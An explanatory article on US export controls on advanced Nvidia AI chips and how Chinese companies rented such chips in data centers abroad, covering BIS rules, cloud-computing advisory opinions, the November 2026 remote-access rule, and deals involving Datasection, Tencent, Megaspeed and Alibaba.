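# How Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad, and what Nvidia's 49% cap changes

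## What do the US chip controls forbid, and where does renting come in?

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions govern which chips may be shipped to which countries and which companies may receive them. Over the same years, many Chinese companies kept using the restricted chips by renting them, over a network, in other companies' data centers outside China. Two changes in November 2026 limited this renting. Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Then, on November 19, a US rule came into force that requires licenses for chips used to give Chinese companies large amounts of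 computing power.

### AI chips and the companies that rent them out

An AI chip is a processor that multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total, very quickly. An AI model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters over a huge body of examples, then run it to answer users' requests. Both tasks consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), so named because they were first used for computer graphics.

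Training a large model takes thousands of these chips. Nvidia's datasheet for its H100 chip lists 80 gigabytes of memory and includes a projection for training a model with 395 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model occupies about 790 gigabytes, so storing it would take ten H100s and leave almost no memory for the training itself. The projected training time is 20 hours, on a chart that extends to 8,000 chips. If that figure assumes all 8,000, the training requires as much computing as a single H100 could do in about eighteen years.

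The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the job, so eight thousand chips scattered across separate offices would be of little use. The H100's direct link to neighboring chips runs at 900 gigabytes per second, according to Nvidia's product page, and another network joins the servers into one cluster. A developer therefore has to build a data center full of linked chips, with enough electricity and cooling to run them, or rent time in someone else's.

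Companies that run such buildings sell different things. The simplest kind, a data center operator, sells the use of the machines in its halls, along with the power, cooling and network connection they need. A general cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents out AI chips alongside many other services, including storage, databases and ordinary servers. A neocloud is a newer kind of company that mostly rents out AI chips. All three count as operators here because in each case the customer logs in from somewhere else, sends over its data and programs, and collects the results, while the chip stays where it is.

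### The first limits, and how regulators score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, set the first limits on October 7, 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the list of goods that cannot be shipped to China without an export license, which is BIS's permission for the shipment. BIS announced that it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

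BIS said it imposed the rule because China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveil its own citizens. The rule also covered certain chips made outside the United States with American technology. Without that provision, it would have achieved little, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips.

To decide which chips count as advanced, the regulators needed a number. The one they use now is total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full definition:

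TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. The speed on a manufacturer's datasheet usually includes this doubling already, so it equals "2 × MacTOPS". If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest score. It excludes speeds that depend on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips over zeros in the data.

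Nvidia's datasheet lists the faster version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, and half that, 1,979 trillion, without it. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit rate is 1,979 trillion with sparsity and 989.5 trillion without, and 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. A chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long therefore gets the same score. The H100's TPP is more than three times the control threshold of 4,800.

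### The tightening of October 2023

The 2022 limits contained a second test, which measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia designed legal versions of its chips for the Chinese market that stayed under this test's threshold. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that these versions could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had blocked.

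The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17 of that year, dropped the data-exchange test and set new criteria. A data center chip now falls under the strictest controls if its TPP reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its performance density reaches 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimeters. CSET infers from the double condition that officials worried buyers would make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A TPP threshold of 1,600 alone would have caught those chips, but also discontinued models and gaming hardware that officials did not want to control, so the rule uses density to separate new, efficient designs from old ones.

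The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS was concerned that chips would pass through them to China. In addition, a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China now needs a license to receive a controlled chip anywhere in the world. BIS justified this change by citing the risk of Chinese companies "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their models there. According to CSET, an application to ship H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, would probably fail, while one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably succeed.

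In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the framework, but after another policy change in January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that it had still not formally done so. Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the limits for China. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and relented three months later.

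### The H200 exception of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is closely related to the H100 and much stronger than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on January 15, 2026. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 also meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second.

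An applicant must meet a long list of conditions to get case-by-case review, which can still end in a denial. Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, exports must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers, and the total computing performance shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test samples from each shipment within the country.

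The laboratory requirement forces chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government collects its share through a 25% tariff on such chips as they enter the United States, imposed by a presidential proclamation signed when the rule came out.

The applicant must also certify that no military or intelligence user is involved, describe the physical security at the receiving site, and explain how the recipient will screen its customers. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the applicant must give BIS a list of the remote users in China and seven other countries, including foreign subsidiaries of companies from those countries.

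Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300, exceed the limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to them. It also applies to H200s shipped from outside the United States and to H200s bound for a Chinese company's premises in a third country. Oddly, this means Alibaba can hope for a license to install H200s in China but should expect a refusal if it wants to put the same chips in its own data center in Singapore.

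### What reached China, and Beijing's own limits

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But on November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had none in its forecast.

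By then, much of the obstruction came from China. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but the Chinese government wants its industry to depend less on American technology and has rationed the chips. About a year before Nvidia's cap became public, it banned foreign AI chips from data centers that receive state funding, a measure Stan describes as support for domestic suppliers. It also required case-by-case approval for H200 imports. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that the US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne similarly reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's consent.

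A Chinese developer that wanted a large cluster of advanced Nvidia chips at home thus faced restrictions from both the US and Chinese governments, and the US barred exports of the B300 and related chips to China in any case. Developers could get around this by smuggling chips in or by renting them abroad, and renting did not require anyone to break the law.

### Where renting comes in

A license requirement arises when somebody ships a chip or transfers it to a new holder, and a tenant who logs in from Beijing to a machine in another country does neither. CSET wrote in 2023 that the new rules stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their own data centers abroad, but that those companies and their foreign subsidiaries could still rent the same chips from operators headquartered elsewhere, including in the US. The user lists in the H200 rule show that BIS was aware of remote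 use, but BIS made them a condition of a license for shipping chips to China. That condition did not apply to a B300 shipped to a non-Chinese operator in a country where the shipment needed no license.

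## Why was it legal to rent chips that could not be bought?

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to items, meaning hardware, software and "technology" (technical knowledge such as designs and manuals). A company may need a license to export an item from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country to a new user or use. To tell whether a deal needs a license, the company therefore has to work out which item moved and who received it.

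An offshore rental involves two events, often months apart. First, a supplier ships chips to the operator of a data center in, say, Malaysia. This is an export or a reexport, and BIS can require a license for it. Later, a Chinese company logs in to use the chips, which stay where they are. Under opinions BIS had issued years before the chip controls, this remote access counted as a service, and the regulations mostly do not cover services.

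### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

In October 2008 an applicant asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how its export regulations applied to companies that let customers store data or run programs on remote computers. BIS answered with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts an applicant describes. BIS (2009) wrote that offering computing capacity was not subject to the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

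Since the provider exported nothing, it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It also did not become the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines and took home, because the customers got the main benefit of sending that data abroad. When a company rents chips to train an AI model, that data includes the model.

Under the opinion, a provider was still exporting if it sent controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the system, to its customer. Americans also needed a license for any service, including cloud computing, if they knew it would directly assist a missile program in certain countries or a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere. BIS treated a provider as knowing this if it was aware of a high probability that its service would be used that way.

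BIS also considered computers exported from the United States on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria would not use them, even remotely. It held that the condition still applied if the new owner used the computer to provide a service that was itself uncontrolled. BIS then made an exception for clouds that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given user was using. Outside that exception, BIS could still influence who logged in to a computer by attaching conditions to its shipment. It did so again in the H200 rule of January 2026, which required license applicants to list their remote users.

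In 2014, a second applicant asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about online stores whose customers run programs on the store's server without downloading them. Some of the programs contained strong encryption, and sending a copy to many foreign governments would have required a license. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no basis for requiring a license when those governments used the software on a server in the United States, because no software left the country. Using it on a server abroad was not a reexport either. Those governments could therefore use programs that nobody could send them without a license, and the same reasoning applies to chips rented offshore.

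DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarized the opinions at the time, thought that the new letter and the earlier opinions together fully explained how cloud companies could legally serve customers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security still listed the 2009 opinion on its website in May 2026. By then, customers could rent clusters of thousands of AI chips.

### Two data centers in Malaysia

Unlike renting chips abroad, buying them required a license, because the November 2023 requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

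In early 2026, if a Chinese internet company's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 5,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a data center in Malaysia, its supplier would need a license because the parent was in China, and BIS would presume denial. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could receive the same chips without a license, even if it planned to rent them to that Chinese internet company, because BIS was not then enforcing any license requirement on shipments to Malaysia as such. Engineers in Beijing could train the same model on the rented chips as on chips the subsidiary owned.

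Because the Malaysian operator owns the chips, it can cut off its tenant, and the tenant cannot ship the chips to Shenzhen. But while the lease lasts, the tenant gets as much computing as it would if it owned them.

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether even the first data center still needed a license. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) traced the confusion to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide framework. In January 2025, the rule moved the existing license requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, as one piece of a much larger licensing system. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, companies could not tell whether the older one still applied.

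On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) that exporters therefore cannot rely on a customer's address and have to trace the customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. The firm also noted that the guidance refers to BIS's procedure for reporting one's own violations, which may mean that BIS planned to look harder at past shipments.

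The guidance made one concession. "Until further notice", it did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using their chips. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), took this to cover data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. The guidance also did not mention renting, so it left the rules on renting unchanged.

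### Attempts to close the gap

US officials had been trying to do something about the second data center for more than two years. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required American cloud companies to verify each foreign customer's identity and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks. BIS based the proposal on presidential emergency powers, so it did not have to argue that renting out a chip counted as exporting anything.

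The proposal would have given the government information about rentals without stopping most of them. The Commerce Department could have restricted accounts only after tying a foreign person or country to malicious cyber activity. The duties would have applied to American providers and their resellers, but not to a Malaysian operator that had bought its own Nvidia chips. When BIS consulted on an earlier outline of the plan, some companies warned that restrictions would drive customers to foreign competitors, and others doubted that identity checks would catch people who knew how to evade them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

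The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued that same month, would have gone much further. Two of its provisions dealt with renting directly. The rule made the weights of the most powerful unpublished models a controlled item. (Weights are a model's parameters, and whoever has them can run the model.) BIS warned cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside a short list of allied countries train such a model, and the customer exported the weights without a license, they would have aided a violation.

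The other provision covered chips shipped to the allied countries under an exception to the worldwide license requirement. The chips' owner had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before renting them to companies from countries not on the list for training such models.

Both provisions kept to the reasoning of 2009 and did not treat logging in to a computer as an export. Instead, BIS controlled the file that the customer would take away and attached a condition to the shipment of the chips. A Chinese company that rented chips to run an existing model, or to train one below the threshold, would not have triggered either provision, although the worldwide license requirement might still have kept the chips from reaching the operator it rented from.

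Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells's *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). They never had to, because BIS gave up enforcement that month amid protests from industry and US allies, the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Instead, BIS warned industry in May 2025 that a supplier might need a license to ship chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew that the company would use them to train AI models for Chinese customers and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who supported such training might need a license too. The warnings mattered to anyone dealing with a Chinese defense contractor, but they did little to restrict rentals to an operator's usual tenants, such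 as online retailers or chatbot developers with no known military customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress concluded that BIS lacked the legal power to regulate remote use of chips. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the law firm Latham & Watkins describes a "perceived" gap in the agency's authority. It thinks the recent chip controls drew attention to the gap and helped the Act pass the House.

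The Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute. According to BillTrack50's summary, the House version covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, when that use poses a serious national security risk. It includes both negligent and deliberate access.

The Act would abandon the reasoning of 2009 by letting BIS license or forbid the login itself. BIS could then regulate access to chips that had been in a foreign data center for years, without waiting for someone to ship or transfer them. The Act would not ban any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to decide which kinds of access to restrict.

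The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The committee already had a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced in December.

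Neither bill had advanced by June 2026. On June 9, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* entry listed the January 13 referral as the House bill's last action. On June 11, WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* entry listed the Senate version as in committee too. There is no sign of a Senate vote on either bill since.

### Were some past rentals unlawful after all?

BIS eventually acted by regulation. Like the agency's earlier attempts, its rule of November 19, 2026 ties the main license requirement to the supply of chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to give Chinese companies large amounts of compute. The rule's effect on rentals that began before that date is disputed. BIS asserts in the rule that some earlier deployments were already unlawful, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about those deployments "significant but contestable".

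The law firm Wiley gives the conventional reading in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS said in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley therefore concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not be exported without a license. On this view, the rule restricts access that used to be allowed, and operators that provided it before the rule did nothing wrong.

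The government might use the wording of the 2023 requirement to argue the opposite. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It describes the existing requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and "for" is broader than "to". Suppose the Malaysian operator orders its 5,000 B300s only after a Chinese company has signed a lease for all of them, and builds the cluster to that company's specifications. The government could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the start, so the shipment had needed a license.

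The 2009 opinion would be a weak defense in such a case. It covered computing services and left shipments of the computers under the ordinary export rules. BIS also warned that different facts might bring different obligations. The applicant had described providers that could not see what their customers were running, whereas an operator that builds a cluster for one tenant knows a good deal about that tenant.

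This argument has several problems. BIS used "to" and "for" interchangeably in its May 2026 guidance, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* paraphrases the 2023 requirement as one on exports "to an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a tenant uses the chips but never receives them. The AI Diffusion Rule is also evidence against the argument, since the owner's promise not to rent out its chips for certain training would have been partly redundant if renting them to Chinese companies had already been illegal.

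BIS's own description of the November rule also fits the conventional reading better. The agency writes of "new restrictions", and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipment, which implies that the two had differed. Data centers that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. BIS threatens those that don't get one with "future export restrictions", which would be an odd penalty if their conduct had been illegal all along. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes", a word people usually use for conduct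 that a law fails to reach.

Whether a rental was legal probably depends on the deal. If an operator bought chips for its general business and later rented some to a Chinese company, the facts closely match those of the 2009 opinion, and the case against the operator looks weak. If the operator was a front for a Chinese company that really owned the chips, the supplier needed a license under any reading of the rules. The supplier also needed one if it knew the chips would serve Chinese military intelligence. The hard case is a cluster built to order for a single Chinese tenant. To keep the tenant, the operator must now apply for a license, which means describing the arrangement to the agency that may think it was illegal.

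## How does an offshore rental work, and who took part?

Two news investigations turned offshore rental into a public controversy. *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route*, a Wall Street Journal article by Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026), reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a multibillion-dollar business by cultivating Asian companies that could serve Chinese customers, many of them from data centers in Malaysia. The second investigation, an exclusive advertised above The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, covered his ties to Alice Huang, who is not related to him and used to run one of those companies, the Singapore-based neocloud Megaspeed.

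The Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly rents Nvidia chips in Japan and Australia from Datasection, a Japanese neocloud. This deal makes the chain of sales easier to follow than the Megaspeed case, much of which is in dispute.

### One deal, from Nvidia to Tencent

Benzinga (2025) reports that Datasection sold marketing services until 2024, when it moved into AI infrastructure. In July 2025 Datasection (2025) announced that it had procured 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a cluster in Osaka. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which is off limits to buyers in China. Datasection also planned a cluster twice that size in Sydney, using the newer B300.

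Inventec, a Taiwanese company, was the server maker for the Sydney cluster. A server maker buys chips from Nvidia, installs them alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections, and sells the working computer. Datasection agreed to buy 1,250 of these servers with eight chips each, or 10,000 in total, according to Lee and Chen in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. Once Datasection has paid for a server, Nvidia and Inventec have no money at stake in it.

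Datasection owns the chips and rents out the computing to a customer it describes only as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". Barron's identified the customer as Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

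The Financial Times, which Wccftech quotes, also named Tencent and said the two companies deal through a third party. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, possibly the same ones, but nobody involved has denied the story. The Financial Times put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, or at least $80,000 per chip.

The tenant's engineers start the training job over the network and fix it when it fails, while technicians at the site replace broken parts. When training ends, the engineers download the weights. The weights of the 395-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's H100 projection take up 790 gigabytes and would download in about eleven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes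 that Tencent's arrangement did not violate the rules at the time.

Datasection carries most of the commercial risk. In April 2026 it reported delays in Sydney because materials and equipment had arrived late. The delays helped push its sales for the year to March about 10% below its own revised forecast, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Tencent's main risk is losing access to the chips, which it doesn't own, if Datasection fails or the US changes its rules.

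### Leasing a whole cluster

In ordinary cloud use, by contrast, a customer opens an account, rents eight chips for an afternoon, and stops paying when the job ends. The cloud company chooses which machines run the job and loses money when they sit idle.

Training a large model can take weeks or months, and an hourly service rarely has enough linked chips free in one place to do it. So the developer reserves a whole cluster, often before the operator has bought the chips, and usually pays whether or not it uses them. Its engineers can choose the layout, install their own software and keep other customers off the machines. The operator gets a predictable income that it can show to a bank, but it comes to depend on one customer. If Tencent left, Datasection would need another customer for thousands of Blackwell chips in Sydney.

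A long lease is also much closer to ownership than an hourly rental is. Datasection wrote that it was building the Osaka cluster "in response to a request from a potential client". If that client was Tencent, the cluster was built to order for a Chinese tenant, and BIS now questions whether such arrangements were legal.

### Why the data centers went to Johor

The largest known deals are in Southeast Asia. The center of the business became Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Industry leaders told Emont and colleagues that Chinese customers could make Malaysia the world's second-largest data center hub, after Virginia.

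Singapore has good network connections and many Chinese companies' regional offices, but little spare land or electricity. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) attributes some of Johor's business to spillover demand from Singapore. The newest sites need several hundred megawatts each, and Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, expects the supply of land and power to determine how fast each part of Malaysia grows. Emont and colleagues describe one site at Senawang, about an hour from Kuala Lumpur, that covers the area of 117 football fields.

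Johor is also fairly close to China. It is about 2,600 kilometers from Hong Kong, and light in an optical fiber can make the round trip in about 26 milliseconds, compared with at least 120 between Virginia and Shanghai. The difference hardly affects training, but it matters to a company that serves users in Asia from the same chips. Malaysia is also in the same time zone as Beijing, so engineers in China and technicians in Johor can work the same hours.

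The rules also favored Malaysia. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states have land and energy, but advanced chips shipped there have needed a license since 2023. Malaysian operators without a Chinese parent needed no license in practice until November 2026.

ByteDance became the most important tenant. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the Journal's reporting that ByteDance is the anchor customer for roughly $2.5 billion of hardware run in Malaysia by a neocloud called Aolani. ByteDance also reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, a Singapore-based company that builds data centers in Johor. Alibaba plans to use Nvidia-powered servers at the Senawang site, which is backed by the investment company BlackRock.

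Banks lent heavily because of this demand. Hsiao (2026) reports in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* that seven banks provided DayOne with another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for Johor in October 2026, doubling the total to 30 billion. If ByteDance accounts for nearly 70% of DayOne's business, the banks share the risk that this one Chinese company will lose access to the chips. Aolani also planned to expand, from about 80 megawatts in Malaysia to as much as 580 by 2027, but it had signed only letters of intent for the extra capacity, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

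Demand for Malaysian data centers also comes from outside China, and Lee expects Microsoft and Google to drive the next wave of growth there. Alibaba has opened its own data centers in Johor, but it would need a license to put restricted chips in them, so it has to rent those chips. Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand are the most exposed to a change in US policy, and The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

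### Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba

Megaspeed's business with Alibaba is the best documented of the rental deals because Reuters obtained access to internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The main findings appear in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, and the largest transactions appear in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The entries add up to US$13.3 billion, but this total does not measure what Megaspeed spent or earned, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licenses that some of the deals may have required.

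Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered most of the hardware from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Aivres has ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur, which the US blacklisted in 2023. The records list these orders:

| Nvidia chip | Units ordered | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 249 modules | $804 million, plus $136 million for components | 17,900 |
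| H100 | 2,362 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| H200 | 2,248 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| H100 | 1,088 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| H200 | 818 servers | about $199 million | 6,500 |

The last column is an estimate based on eight chips per server, the usual number, and 72 per GB300 module. The modules are probably full racks, since they cost $3.2 million each, compared with about $244,000 for a server, and Nvidia's standard rack for this generation holds 72 chips.

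The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Two of its agreements with Megaspeed closely match the orders in the table. One, for $445 million, involves 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers in the second-largest server order. The other, for $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), with delivery due by February 28, 2026. That capacity works out to exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, which is the speed of a 72-chip rack working with 16-bit numbers.

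Speedmatrix very likely ordered those racks for Apex. If so, it agreed to pay $940 million for the hardware and to receive $1.1 billion for its use. That leaves $160 million for electricity, the building and profit, unless Apex also pays other fees.

Apex also seems to have financed much of the business, through refundable deposits so large that they were in effect loans from the tenant to the operator. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, although AsiaOne describes the second as an order. Both come to about $3.45 million per unit. Speedmatrix's GB300 modules cost $3.2 million each without the additional components and $3.8 million with them, so the deposits would have covered most or all of the price of similar hardware.

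Apex had some security for its lending. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found corporate records of a June 2024 agreement in which Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in case Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026. If the pledge covers the Nvidia servers, Apex would need a US license to take them, because it is an Alibaba subsidiary and the chips are restricted.

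Speedmatrix also needed data center space, and in May 2025 it recorded a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity with YTL DC South, a Malaysian landlord. The agreement was worth $897 million and required a $300 million bank guarantee. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor.

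Apex's main agreement ends in March 2028, about four years before a seven-year lease starting in 2025 would end. Speedmatrix would have to keep paying rent after that even if Alibaba left, and its chips would be several generations old. The landlord's guarantee covers only a third of the rent, so YTL would share the loss if Speedmatrix failed. Landlords can also end the relationship. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US blacklisted it in November 2026.

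### What Megaspeed's critics allege

According to its filings, Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International, and took its present name in March 2023. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which dates Megaspeed's founding to 2023, reports that Nvidia approved it as a cloud company within four days of its creation and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A single large tenant willing to pay in advance could explain this fast growth, so the growth is not evidence of wrongdoing. But it raises the question of how well Nvidia had checked a company with almost no history in the business.

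In May 2026, Culper Research alleged that Alibaba had secretly paid for Megaspeed's chips and suggested that billions of dollars had passed through Apex. Culper, an investment firm, stood to gain from the accusation because it had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, but the deposits that Reuters later found fit the allegation fairly well. The deposits do not show whether Megaspeed was an independent operator with a generous customer or a front for Alibaba, and the legality of the original chip purchases may depend on which it was.

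A more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips into China. Parekh writes that the Journal saw records of Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips to companies there, but the records did not show what it delivered. The records Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China, nor do they show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The US blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex on November 23, 2026, citing concerns about diversion.

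Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025 and has had no role since (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Singapore's home affairs ministry says she was the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers at the time of a US inspection that June. Singapore police found too little evidence to charge her, but said she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Alibaba disputes Apex's blacklisting and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

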